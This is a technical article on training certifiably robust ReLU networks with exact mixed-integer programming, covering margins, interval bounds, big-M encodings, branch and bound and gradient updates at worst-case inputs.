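# Training certifiably robust neural networks with exact mixed-integer programming: cost, tightening, warm starts and relaxations

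## What certified robust training asks for

A neural network can classify an input correctly but misclassify an adversarial example, a copy of the input with changes too small for a person to notice. Certified robust training aims to produce networks for which it is possible to prove after training, one input at a time, that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance. A mixed-integer program (MIP), an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can determine exactly whether one exists within that distance for a given network and input. Using MIPs during training is harder because training visits every example many times and changes the weights between visits, so each exact answer soon goes out of date.

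### The classifier, the radius and the margin

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(·, 0): it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, write a network with $l$ layers as

$$z_1 = x,\qquad \hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i,\qquad z_i = \max(\hat z_i, 0),\qquad f_\theta(x) = \hat z_l .$$

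Here $x$ is the input, such as the pixel values of an image, and $\theta$ denotes all the weight matrices $W_i$ and offsets $b_i$. The last layer has no ReLU and produces one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to each input coordinate. The box $B_\varepsilon(x_0)$ contains every input whose coordinates all lie within $\varepsilon$ of those of the original input $x_0$. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, common radii are 0.1 for handwritten digits and 2/255, or two steps on a 256-step brightness scale, for small colour photographs. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, also restrict the box to valid images, since an attacker cannot submit pixel values outside the valid range.

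If $y$ is the correct class and $j$ a rival, the margin against $j$ is the difference of their scores,

$$m_j(x) = f_\theta(x)_y - f_\theta(x)_j .$$

The network cannot predict rival class $j$ at a point where the margin $m_j$ is positive. It is therefore robust at $x_0$ when the minimum of $m_j$ over the whole box is positive for every rival $j$, so verification only has to find the sign of each minimum.

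A network small enough to work out by hand shows what is at stake. Let the input be a single number, with $x_0 = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, let the hidden layer hold the two neurons max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), and let there be two classes with margin

$$m(x) = 2 - 1.5\,\max(x,0) - \max(-x,0).$$

The margin is 2 at the original input. It falls to 1 at the left end of the box and to 0.5 at the right end. The smallest margin is 0.5, so the network is robust.

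### The objective

Ordinary training looks for weights with a low average loss on the examples as they stand. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each example's loss with the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)\Big].$$

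In practice, the expectation is an average over the training set. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss of one example under the current weights, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these losses. To get the outer gradient, Mądry and colleagues take an input that attains the inner maximum and differentiate the loss there, as if it were an ordinary training example. An exact solver would find this worst input from the original example and the current weights.

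With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the link to the margins is explicit. The loss at an input equals

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-m_j(x)}\Big),$$

so it rises as margins shrink. With two classes there is one margin, and the input that minimises it also maximises the loss; in the small network the worst-case loss is log(1 + e^−0.5), about 0.47. With ten classes a complication appears. One perturbation may minimise the margin against class 3 and a different one the margin against class 8. Putting all the separate minima into the formula then describes an attack that no single input carries out, and the result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss even when the solver has computed every minimum exactly. For certification this does not matter, because only the signs count. Anyone who wants the exact loss in training has to keep the difference in mind.

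### Two cheap answers

In ordinary practice, nobody computes the inner maximum exactly, because the exact worst-case loss is as hard to compute as the verification problem (*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, 2026). Training methods instead approximate the maximum from below or from above.

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts somewhere in the box, takes a step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest allowed point if it has left the box, and repeats. It finds an actual input, so the worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss at that input, and may be higher. In the small network, PGD started to the left of zero stops at x = −1, with a margin of 1 and a loss of about 0.31, and misses the lower margin on the other side. Restarting from different points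 helps. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five example images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient methods seldom miss anything large, but the researchers note that it does not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss, which a proof must do.

A relaxation bounds the worst-case loss from above by solving an easier problem, one that allows everything the real network can do and some things it cannot. The relaxation that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a lower and an upper limit for each neuron from layer to layer. In the example, each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 1, so IBP concludes that the margin is at least 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the loss at most about 0.97. This bound is valid but too pessimistic to certify anything, because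 it lets both neurons reach 1 together, which no input does. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, built a training method on a tighter relaxation. They described it as erring in the same direction, since it catches every adversarial example but may also flag some harmless inputs. On handwritten digits, they proved that no attack within radius 0.1 could push their network's test error above 5.8%.

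| Method on the small network | Margin | Loss | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD from the left | 1 | 0.31 | the worst-case loss is at least 0.31 |
| Exact minimum | 0.5 | 0.47 | robust |
| IBP | −0.5 | 0.97 | the worst-case loss is at most 0.97; robustness undecided |

Training on the lower value gives networks that resist known attacks but have no proof of robustness. Training on the upper value gives networks that are easier to certify, but it also adjusts the weights to guard against worst cases that cannot occur. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that the resulting networks generally do far worse on unperturbed data than conventionally trained ones. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the leading methods now combine adversarial training with IBP. Exact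 training is meant to avoid both errors by finding the exact value, 0.47. However, a more accurate inner value may not produce a better network, given that IBP has succeeded with such a loose bound.

### Sound and complete, and what a solver returns

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) calls an algorithm sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it can always recognise a true one. IBP is sound but incomplete. Declaring a network robust because PGD found no adversarial example is unsound. A MIP that encodes the network exactly is both sound and complete, given enough time. However, as Li and colleagues recount, complete verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify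 even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method would.

MIP solvers work by branch and bound. For a ReLU network the whole-number variables are mostly zeros and ones that record whether a neuron is on or off. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement and solves the easier problem that remains. If the answer contains a neuron that is, say, 0.6 on, the solver splits the problem in two, one part with the neuron on and one with it off, and treats each part in the same way. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics*, a primer from the maker of a widely used commercial solver, explains the two numbers that the search maintains. When the solver minimises a margin, they are:

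- the incumbent, the best actual solution found so far, here a real perturbed input and its margin;
- the lower bound, a value that the true minimum provably cannot undercut.

The true minimum always lies between the incumbent's objective value and the solver's lower bound. The difference between them is the gap, and when it reaches zero the solver has proved that the incumbent is optimal.

The small network shows the mechanism, with IBP supplying the bounds. Before any split, the lower bound is −0.5, and PGD from the left supplies an incumbent of 1. Now split on the sign of x. For negative x the first neuron is off, so the margin is at least 2 − 1 = 1. For positive x the second neuron is off, and the margin is at least 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The overall lower bound rises to the smaller of the two, 0.5. The point x = 1 attains that value, and the gap closes. (A real solver would bound each part with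 a linear program, which on a network this small gives 0.5 without any split.)

The solver's lower bound is valid even if the solver stops early. Each unexplored part of the search has a relaxed value no higher than its true minimum, and the solver has discarded only parts that could not beat the incumbent. The lower bound is the smallest of these relaxed values, and more time can only raise it. If it is already positive when time runs out, the input is certified against that rival, however wide the gap. If the incumbent is negative, the solver has found an adversarial example. The question stays open only when zero lies between the lower bound and the incumbent. Tjeng and colleagues conclude that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, except that the user can get more answers by extending the limit.

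The MIP gap is a poor stopping rule for certification. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* defines it relative to the incumbent's value, so it becomes very large when a margin is close to zero. It is better to stop once the margin's sign is known. AIMMS's *MIP Best Bound Stop* documents a solver setting that can end the search as soon as the bound reaches a chosen value. Training needs more than the sign, since its gradient depends on which input is worst, but it may not need the whole proof. The same Gurobi page notes that the solver sometimes finds the optimum early and spends the remaining time proving it optimal, which *Introduction and Concepts*, a textbook chapter on MIP heuristics, calls the proof phase. A trainer who wants only the worst input could skip this phase, but would then not know whether the input found is the worst.

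### Three jobs for an exact solver

So far the solver has only searched for the worst input for fixed weights. Every layer is then linear in the input apart from its ReLUs, so an ordinary mixed-integer linear program suffices. A positive bound certifies only one input of one trained network.

A solver can also choose the weights. The data are then constants and the weights are unknowns. From the second layer on, the program multiplies unknown weights by unknown neuron values, and these bilinear products make it much harder to solve. Robust training adds another difficulty, because the weights must work for every point in every box, and there are infinitely many such points, while a MIP can have only finitely many constraints. An optimal solution would prove that no other weights of the same network do better on the training objective, which gradient training never proves.

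The remaining job concerns the training data. Suppose that an attacker, or a faulty sensor, may have altered some training examples within stated limits. The solver looks for the alteration that does the most damage to the trained model, with the learning algorithm itself written into the constraints. Sosnin and colleagues state it as

$$\max_{\tilde D}\; J(\tilde\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde\theta = M(\tilde D),\;\; \tilde D \in \mathcal{T}(D),$$

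where $M$ is the training procedure, $\mathcal{T}(D)$ the set of permitted alterations of the dataset $D$, and $J$ a measure of harm such as the number of test errors. They fix the starting weights and the order of the data, so a certificate holds for one random seed. Because this is a maximisation, the two numbers swap roles: any feasible solution is a working attack, and the solver's upper bound limits what all attacks together can achieve. The weights follow from the data and nobody is free to choose them, yet they vary with it, so bilinear terms turn up here as well.

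"Certified training" can refer to robustness against altered inputs or against altered training data, and a network can have one without the other. Tjeng and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues use the term for methods that minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *MIBP-Cert*, use it for bounding the effect of altered training data. Here it means only training that lowers a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, with the aim of proving robustness afterwards. A "training-run certificate" is a proof that no allowed change to the training data would change the trained model's prediction.

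### The decisions in order

Anyone who wants exact solutions in training should first decide what the solver will be used for, since this determines what it may vary and what the finished proof covers. The next step is to specify the program's network, perturbations and objective. The objective can be a margin, whose sign is enough for a proof, or a loss, whose value is useful for training.

MNIST, the standard handwritten-digit set, has 60,000 training images and ten classes, so each image has nine rival classes. Solving a separate mixed-integer program for each rival takes 540,000 solves per pass over the data, or 54 million over a hundred passes. The weights change during training, so bounds computed for earlier weights no longer hold. To reduce the computation, a practitioner may solve for only some of the examples, only late in training, or only up to a time limit.

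The remedy depends on which side of the gap is not improving. If the lower bound will not rise, the formulation needs tighter constraints or tighter bounds on the neurons. If the incumbent is poor, a good attack can supply a better starting point. If a single solve takes too long regardless of its gap, it may be sensible to train on a relaxation and use the exact solver only at the end.

Kaulen and colleagues describe the convention for the final check, which is to report accuracy on clean test inputs next to certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a complete verifier proves that the classification holds over the whole box. Inputs that the verifier leaves undecided count as uncertified. A longer time limit per input can therefore raise certified accuracy without any change to the weights, so the limit should be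 the same for every network under comparison.

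## Writing the worst-case input as a mixed-integer program

When the weights are fixed, the ReLUs are the only part of the problem that an ordinary linear program cannot express. Each ReLU follows one of two linear rules depending on its input, and the mixed-integer program uses a binary variable to record which rule applies. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), a paper on faster verification, describes this program as the basis of many verification algorithms.

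### The constraints

Each input coordinate gets a lower and an upper limit. For images with pixels between 0 and 1, coordinate $k$ must satisfy

$$\max(0,\;x_{0,k}-\varepsilon)\;\le\; x_k\;\le\;\min(1,\;x_{0,k}+\varepsilon).$$

A black pixel can only become brighter, so at radius 0.1 it ranges from 0 to 0.1, an interval half as wide as a mid-grey pixel's. Each linear layer becomes an equality constraint, $\hat z_{i+1}=W_i z_i+b_i$.

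For the ReLUs, take one neuron with input $s$ and output $h=\max(s,0)$. Suppose that over the whole box $s$ provably stays between a negative lower limit $\underline s$ and a positive upper limit $\overline s$. Tjeng and colleagues describe such a neuron with one binary variable $a$ and four inequalities:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge s,\qquad h\le \overline s\,a,\qquad h\le s-\underline s\,(1-a).$$

If $a=0$, the constraints $h\ge 0$ and $h\le\overline s\,a$ force $h=0$, and $h\ge s$ then requires $s\le 0$. The last inequality becomes $h\le s-\underline s$, which holds because $h=0$ and $s\ge\underline s$. If $a=1$, the constraints $h\ge s$ and $h\le s$ force $h=s$, and $h\ge 0$ then requires $s\ge 0$. The inequality $h\le\overline s$ is redundant in this case. So $a$ indicates whether the neuron is on ($a=1$) or off ($a=0$), and at $s=0$ either value gives the same output.

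The limits $\underline s$ and $\overline s$ are the big-M constants, which must be large enough that an inequality has no effect when it should not apply. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that the inequalities describe the ReLU exactly whenever the limits are valid. Joining the neurons through the linear layers then describes the whole network exactly.

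For a rival class $j$, the program minimises the margin $m_j$, which is linear in the program's variables because the last layer has no ReLU. When the solver finishes, it returns the smallest margin and an input that attains it.

Tjeng and colleagues handle all the rivals in one program. They ask for an allowed input at which some rival scores higher than the correct class, and if the solver proves that none exists, the network is robust there. This requires the highest rival score, $t=\max_j f_j$. Let $\underline f_j$ be a lower limit on the score of rival $j$, and let $\overline f_{-j}$ be the largest upper limit among the other rivals. With a binary $c_j$ for each rival, the constraints are

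$$t\ge f_j,\qquad t\le f_j+(1-c_j)\,(\overline f_{-j}-\underline f_j),\qquad \sum_j c_j=1.$$

The rival with $c_j=1$ attains the maximum. For ten classes, one program replaces nine but needs up to nine more binary variables. It often needs fewer, because a rival can be dropped if its upper bound is below another class's lower bound. On one handwritten-digit network that Wong and Kolter trained with their relaxation, Tjeng and colleagues could eliminate an average of 6.6 of the nine rivals before solving.

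### Neuron bounds and stable neurons

The program needs limits for every neuron before the solver can start. IBP supplies them. If the outputs of the previous layer lie between $p_k$ and $q_k$, and the neuron has weights $w_k$ and offset $b$, then

$$\underline s=b+\sum_k\min(w_kp_k,\,w_kq_k),\qquad \overline s=b+\sum_k\max(w_kp_k,\,w_kq_k).$$

The ReLU replaces negative limits by zero, and the calculation moves on to the next layer.

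A neuron whose lower limit is at least zero is always on, so the program sets $h=s$. If the upper limit is at most zero, the neuron is always off and $h=0$. Neurons of both kinds are stable and need no binary variable, so only unstable neurons, whose limits have opposite signs, need one. The number of binary variables therefore depends on the network, the input and the radius.

In the first layer, IBP gives the tightest possible limits because the input coordinates vary independently. In deeper layers it treats neurons as independent when they are not, and the errors accumulate. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, found that the constants typically grow exponentially with depth. A tighter method solves two linear programs per neuron, one to minimise its input and one to maximise it, with every binary variable relaxed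 to a number between 0 and 1. On 1,080 small two-input networks, this roughly halved the distance between the limits, made another 5.5% of the neurons stable on average and cut the final program's solving time to about 57% of its previous value, not counting the time spent solving the bounding programs.

The presolve of Tjeng and colleagues (2017) runs IBP on each neuron first and uses linear programming only on neurons that IBP does not show to be stable. Tighter bounds on a stable neuron would not simplify the program any further. When the researchers skipped the IBP stage, the search trees stayed the same size but the bounds took more than twice as long to compute.

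The same study shows that a network's size can be a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Two of its digit classifiers have an identical architecture with 4,804 ReLUs. At radius 0.1, an average of 121 were unstable in the one trained on Wong and Kolter's relaxation, compared with 546 in the one trained against PGD attacks, which took far longer to verify. A much larger colour-image network, with 107,496 ReLUs, had about 1,900 unstable ones at radius 8/255. All of these networks were trained for robustness in some way, and training can also directly encourage neurons to be stable. Networks trained without regard to verification can be much harder to verify. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) ran a full MIP for up to 10,000 seconds per image on a digit network with only 500 ReLUs. It certified 40% of the images, although attacks had broken only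 about 10%.

### A network with two hidden neurons

A network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, is small enough to solve completely by hand. Its hidden neurons and margin are

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad m=2.5-h_1-h_2.$$

Both sums range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. With $s_1=x_1+x_2$ and $s_2=x_1-x_2$, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\min\quad & 2.5-h_1-h_2\\
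\text{subject to}\quad & -1\le x_1,x_2\le 1,\\
& h_i\ge 0,\quad h_i\ge s_i,\quad h_i\le 2a_i,\quad h_i\le s_i+2(1-a_i),\\
& a_i\in\{0,1\},\qquad i=1,2.
\end{aligned}$$

IBP bounds each neuron above by 2, so its lower bound on the margin is 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. But the two neurons cannot both equal 2 for the same input, because $h_1=2$ requires $x_2=1$ and $h_2=2$ requires $x_2=-1$. Liao and colleagues use the same pair of neurons to show how interval bounds can be too loose.

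The linear relaxation lets each $a_i$ take any value from 0 to 1. The largest output it allows for a given input $s$ is then the value at which the two upper inequalities meet, namely

$$h\le\frac{\overline s\,(s-\underline s)}{\overline s-\underline s}.$$

This is the straight line that joins the ReLU's values at its two limits. Together with $h\ge 0$ and $h\ge s$ it encloses a triangle, and the relaxation accepts any point inside it. Here the line is $h_i\le(s_i+2)/2$. Adding the two lines gives

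$$h_1+h_2\le\frac{(x_1+x_2+2)+(x_1-x_2+2)}{2}=x_1+2\le 3,$$

so the relaxed minimum is −0.5. This improves on IBP because $x_2$ cancels: the linear program keeps track of the fact that both neurons depend on the same input. It still cannot certify the network, even though the limits of −2 and 2 are the best possible. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, showed that the triangle is as tight as possible for a ReLU of a single variable but not for one that follows a linear layer, and they derived stronger formulations for that case.

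One relaxed optimum is $x=(1,0)$ with $h_1=h_2=1.5$ and $a_1=a_2=0.75$. The real network gives $h_1=h_2=1$ at this input, for a margin of 0.5. The solver therefore has an incumbent of 0.5 and a lower bound of −0.5. To close the gap, it splits on the first neuron, solving one linear program with $a_1=0$ and another with $a_1=1$. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) proves that fixing the variable at zero switches the neuron off even though the rest of the program stays relaxed.

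With $h_1$ off, the objective is $2.5-h_2$ and $x_1+x_2$ cannot be positive. The best relaxed solution is $x=(1,-1)$, where $h_2=2$ and the margin is 0.5. Here $a_2=1$, so this is a true network output and the solver does not need to split this branch further.

With $h_1$ on, $h_1$ equals $x_1+x_2$, but $h_2$ may still lie anywhere in its triangle. The relaxed optimum is $x=(1,1)$, with $h_1=2$, $h_2=1$ and $a_2=0.5$, although the real second neuron outputs 0 at this input. The bound stays at −0.5, so the solver has to split on the second neuron as well. If $h_2$ is off, the hidden sum is $x_1+x_2$, which is at most 2. If it is on, the sum is $(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)=2x_1$, which is also at most 2. Both leaves therefore have a bound of 0.5.

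```
root (nothing fixed)        -0.5
├── h1 off                   0.5
└── h1 on                   -0.5
    ├── h1 on, h2 off        0.5
    └── h1 on, h2 on         0.5
```

The lowest bound among the leaves is 0.5, which equals the incumbent, so the minimum is exactly 0.5 and the network is robust.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Certified? |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −1.5 | no |
| Linear relaxation | −0.5 | no |
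| MIP, after five nodes | 0.5 | yes |

The solver found the worst input with the first linear program and used the other four to prove that no input was worse. In general, $n$ unstable neurons allow up to $2^n$ on/off patterns. A solver saves work when one linear program settles several patterns at once, as happened with $h_1$ off.

The program can also keep binaries for only some of the unstable neurons and relax the others, which still gives a valid bound. Liao and colleagues do this to compute limits layer by layer, and report that their way of choosing the neurons needs about one sixth as many binaries as an earlier rule for the same accuracy. The choice matters even in the small network, where a binary for $h_1$ alone would not improve the bound, which would be the lower of 0.5 and −0.5.

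### When the constants are too large or too small

Valid constants always give the right answer in the end, but larger ones weaken the relaxation. At $s=0$, where the true output is zero, the triangle allows outputs up to

$$\frac{\overline s\,|\underline s|}{\overline s+|\underline s|}.$$

In the example, this is 1. If the program used 10 and −10 as limits instead of 2 and −2, the root bound would fall from −0.5 to −8.5, far below the IBP bound. The branch with $h_1$ off would have a bound of −3.5 instead of 0.5, so the solver would have to split it too. The tree would grow from five nodes to seven, but the minimum would still be 0.5.

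Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, explain why this makes the search itself harder. With a constant of 1,000, the relaxation can permit an output of 1 while the binary is only 0.001. If many binaries are that close to zero, their values are little help in choosing where to split next.

Some encodings are looser because they use a single constant for both limits on a neuron's input. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) compares the encoding with separate limits to an older version that uses $M=\max(-\underline s,\overline s)$ for both. For a neuron whose input lies between −1 and 9, the relaxed output at $s=0$ can reach 4.5 with the single constant, 9, but only 0.9 with separate limits. *SART* (2026) still uses the single constant, citing Tjeng and colleagues, although their formulation keeps the limits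 separate.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on the digit network with 121 unstable neurons. With all their improvements, the solver explored an average of 1.9 nodes per image and never had to split for more than 95% of the images. With a single constant per neuron, the average was 1,279 nodes, and 3% of the images timed out. When they computed the limits over all valid images instead of the box around each one, the average was 650 nodes. Limits computed this way can be reused for every image, but they must be recomputed when the weights change. The method probably looks better in this comparison than it would on other networks, because this network was trained in a way that made it easy to bound.

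Constants that are too small are worse, because the program then excludes inputs that an attacker could use. If the upper limits in the example were 0.5, the constraints would exclude every input with $x_1+x_2$ or $x_1-x_2$ above 0.5, and the solver would report a minimum margin of 1.5. That answer would be correct for the program, but the network's true minimum margin would be lower. Reusing limits from earlier weights in a training loop can cause this error.

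Very large constants can also cause rounding errors, because solvers accept a binary variable that is within a small tolerance of 0 or 1. If the tolerance is 0.00001 and the constant is a million, a neuron that counts as off can output 10. Many solvers therefore offer indicator constraints, which state directly that $a=0$ implies $h\le 0$ and leave the constants to the solver. Fang and Serra recommend them for convenience, but not every solver accepts them. The experiments in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) used SYMPHONY, which does not, so the researchers had to convert the indicators back into big-M constraints.

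### What the program can represent exactly

The encoding is exact for any network made of linear and piecewise-linear parts. Tjeng and colleagues count convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks among the linear parts. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values, is also linear after training. A convolution applies the same small filter at many positions, and each position counts as a separate neuron in the program. In the first layer of the 4,804-ReLU network, a filter with 16 weights produces 196 neurons. Fang and Serra warn that the compact notation for convolutions can hide a program too large to solve.

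Max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, needs the same constraints as the highest rival score. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero, still needs only one binary variable. Plate and colleagues use two for a clipped ReLU, which also caps the output. More generally, *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) gives an activation one binary per linear segment and requires exactly one of these binaries to equal 1.

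| Part of the network or loss | In the program | Binaries |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, average pooling, shortcuts | exact | none |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | exact | one per unstable neuron |
| Clipped ReLU | exact | up to two per neuron |
| Max-pooling | exact | one per value that could be the largest |
| Hinge loss | exact | depends on the version |
| Sigmoid or softmax after the last layer, class decision only | exact, by leaving it out | none |
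| Sigmoid, GELU or softmax inside the network | bounds only | depends on the approximation |
| Cross-entropy with three or more classes | bounds only | depends on the approximation |

Smooth functions such as the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, have no linear pieces, but this rarely matters at the end of a network. The sigmoid always rises with its input $s$, so Fang and Serra optimise $s$ instead. A limit on the sigmoid's output also becomes a limit on $s$, because the output is at most $d$ exactly when $s\le\ln\big(d/(1-d)\big)$. Softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities, preserves their order, so the sign of the margin still decides the class.

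This shortcut is not available inside a network, where nonlinearities include hidden sigmoids, the softmax in transformer attention layers, and smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU. The program can enclose each of these between piecewise-linear functions, one above and one below. The resulting margin is a sound lower bound but no longer the exact minimum. Using more pieces brings the bound closer to that minimum but adds binary variables.

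Training requires solving the same problem for the loss. The hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-m)$, where $m$ is the margin against the strongest rival, is piecewise linear and never rises as the margin grows, so its worst case follows from the smallest margin. In the two-neuron network it is 0.5. If the loss sums hinge terms over several rivals, the program can still maximise the sum exactly, with extra binary variables for the terms.

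Cross-entropy is smooth, and the smallest margin fixes its worst case only when there are two classes. With $K$ classes, let $m^*$ be the smallest margin against any rival anywhere in the box. None of the $K-1$ terms $e^{-m_j}$ in the loss can exceed $e^{-m^*}$, and at the worst point for the margin one of them reaches it. Therefore

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-m^*}\big)\;\le\;\text{worst-case loss}\;\le\;\log\!\big(1+(K-1)\,e^{-m^*}\big).$$

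For ten classes and a smallest margin of 0.5, the worst-case loss lies between 0.47 and 1.87. Solving for each rival's minimum separately lowers the upper bound. Tangent planes can raise the lower bound, because cross-entropy is convex in the margins and so lies above all of them. The maximum of several tangent planes is piecewise linear, so the program can maximise it exactly. If training requires an exact worst-case loss with many classes, a hinge loss is a better choice.

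## Training on exact worst cases and what it costs

Exact training alternates between a solver and an ordinary gradient step. Each batch of examples goes through four steps:

1. Compute limits for every neuron under the current weights and build a mixed-integer program for each example.
2. Solve each program for its worst input $x^*$.
3. Hold $x^*$ fixed and take the gradient of the training loss there with respect to the weights.
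4. Average the gradients, update the weights and go on to the next batch.

Adversarial training has the same structure, with PGD in place of the solver. To see what the replacement changes, take the one-input network again and make two of its weights trainable:

$$m(x)=2-a\,\max(x,0)-b\,\max(-x,0),\qquad a=1.5,\; b=1.$$

The solver returns $x=1$, where the two-class loss has a derivative of 0.38 with respect to $a$ and zero with respect to $b$. An update with step size 1 lowers $a$ to 1.12 and raises the smallest margin from 0.5 to 0.88. If PGD starts on the left, it returns $x=-1$ instead. The update there lowers $b$ to 0.73, which improves the margin on the left but leaves the smallest margin at 0.5.

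### Danskin's theorem

The loop treats $x^*$ as a constant, although the worst input depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, justifies this. Let $g(\theta,x')$ be the loss at input $x'$ under weights $\theta$, and let $\phi(\theta)$ be the highest value of $g$ over the box. As Mądry and colleagues state it, the theorem has three conditions:

- the set of allowed inputs is nonempty and compact, which every box is;
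- the loss is differentiable in the weights at each allowed input;
- its gradient is continuous in the weights and the input together.

The worst-case loss then has a slope in every direction $h$ in which the weights can move, namely

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{x^*}\; h^\top\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,x^*),$$

where the maximum runs over all the inputs that tie for worst. If there is only one such input, $\phi$ is differentiable and its gradient equals $\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,x^*)$, the gradient that the loop computes. Close to the current weights, the worst-case loss behaves like the loss at $x^*$, so the two have the same gradient.

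ReLU networks violate the second and third conditions because a ReLU has a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks form a set of measure zero, which training should never hit in practice. This argument is less reassuring for an exact solver than for PGD, because solutions to linear programs tend to be corners of the feasible region, and some of those corners lie exactly on a kink. In the two-neuron network of the previous section, the worst input $(1,-1)$ gives the first neuron an input of exactly zero.

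Ties are a more serious problem. In the same network, every input with $x_1=1$ has the smallest margin, 0.5. Suppose training can change the output weights $u_1$ and $u_2$ in $m=2.5-u_1h_1-u_2h_2$, both of which start at 1. If the solver returns $(1,-1)$, the update lowers only $u_2$, and the smallest margin stays at 0.5 because the margin at $(1,1)$ has not changed. If it returns $(1,0)$, a small update lowers both weights and the smallest margin rises. All of these inputs are exact optima, so the solver's objective does not favor $(1,0)$ over the others.

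A gradient step at an exact worst-case input can also raise the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* gives a counterexample in which this happens at every learning rate. It refutes a corollary by Mądry and colleagues, which said that a step at any single worst input lowers the worst-case loss if the gradient is not zero. The same effect can occur in a network with two weights. One example has margin $v+2wx$ for inputs $x$ between −1 and 1, with $v=1$ and $w=0$, so all inputs tie with margin 1. If the solver returns $x=1$, the update raises $v$ by some $t>0$ and $w$ by $2t$. The margin at $x=-1$ then falls to $1+t-4t=1-3t$.

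The corollary's proof contains an error. Mądry and colleagues show that moving the weights along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and they infer that moving them the opposite way lowers it. This inference holds for a smooth function, but the worst-case loss has a kink where different inputs tie for the highest loss, and there both moves can raise it.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) summarises Danskin's Descent Direction, a remedy proposed alongside the refutation. The method collects several worst-case inputs and searches for the weighted average of their gradients that gives the steepest descent. In the two-weight network, averaging the gradients at $x=1$ and $x=-1$ cancels the change to $w$ and leaves only the increase in $v$, which raises every margin. To use this method in exact training, the solver must find several optimal inputs per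 example, which takes more computation.

Training tends to create ties where there were none. In the one-input network, the updates lower $a$ until it meets $b$, and from then on both ends of the box are equally bad. Small steps can still make progress, because the solver alternates between the two ends and the updates lower $a$ and $b$ in turn. However, a single update with an exact worst input is not guaranteed to be an improvement.

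PGD may also return an input that is not a worst case. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem then does not strictly apply, although adversarial training seems to give good robustness in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that inputs far from the true maximum can give misleading updates. Mądry and colleagues partly defend PGD by arguing that if it stops at a local maximum, the theorem still applies to the part of the box in which that maximum is the highest. The step then reduces the loss at the attack PGD found, but not necessarily elsewhere in the box. An exact solver avoids this error only if it runs until it has proved its answer optimal.

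### Margins instead of cross-entropy

The solver minimises margins because, unlike cross-entropy, they are linear in the program's variables. With one program per rival $j$, it returns the smallest margin $m_j^*$ and an input $x_j^*$ that attains it. Putting these minima into the cross-entropy formula gives the upper bound

$$U(\theta)=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-m_j^*}\Big).$$

If $U$ is below log 2, about 0.69, every smallest margin must be positive and the example is certified. Lowering $U$ is therefore certified training in the strict sense. When each worst input is unique, Danskin's theorem applies to each margin separately and gives the gradient

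$$\nabla U=-\sum_{j\ne y}p_j\,\nabla_\theta\, m_j(x_j^*),\qquad p_j=\frac{e^{-m_j^*}}{1+\sum_{k\ne y}e^{-m_k^*}}.$$

The update for a ten-class problem combines gradients from up to nine inputs and gives the most weight to the rival classes with the smallest margins.

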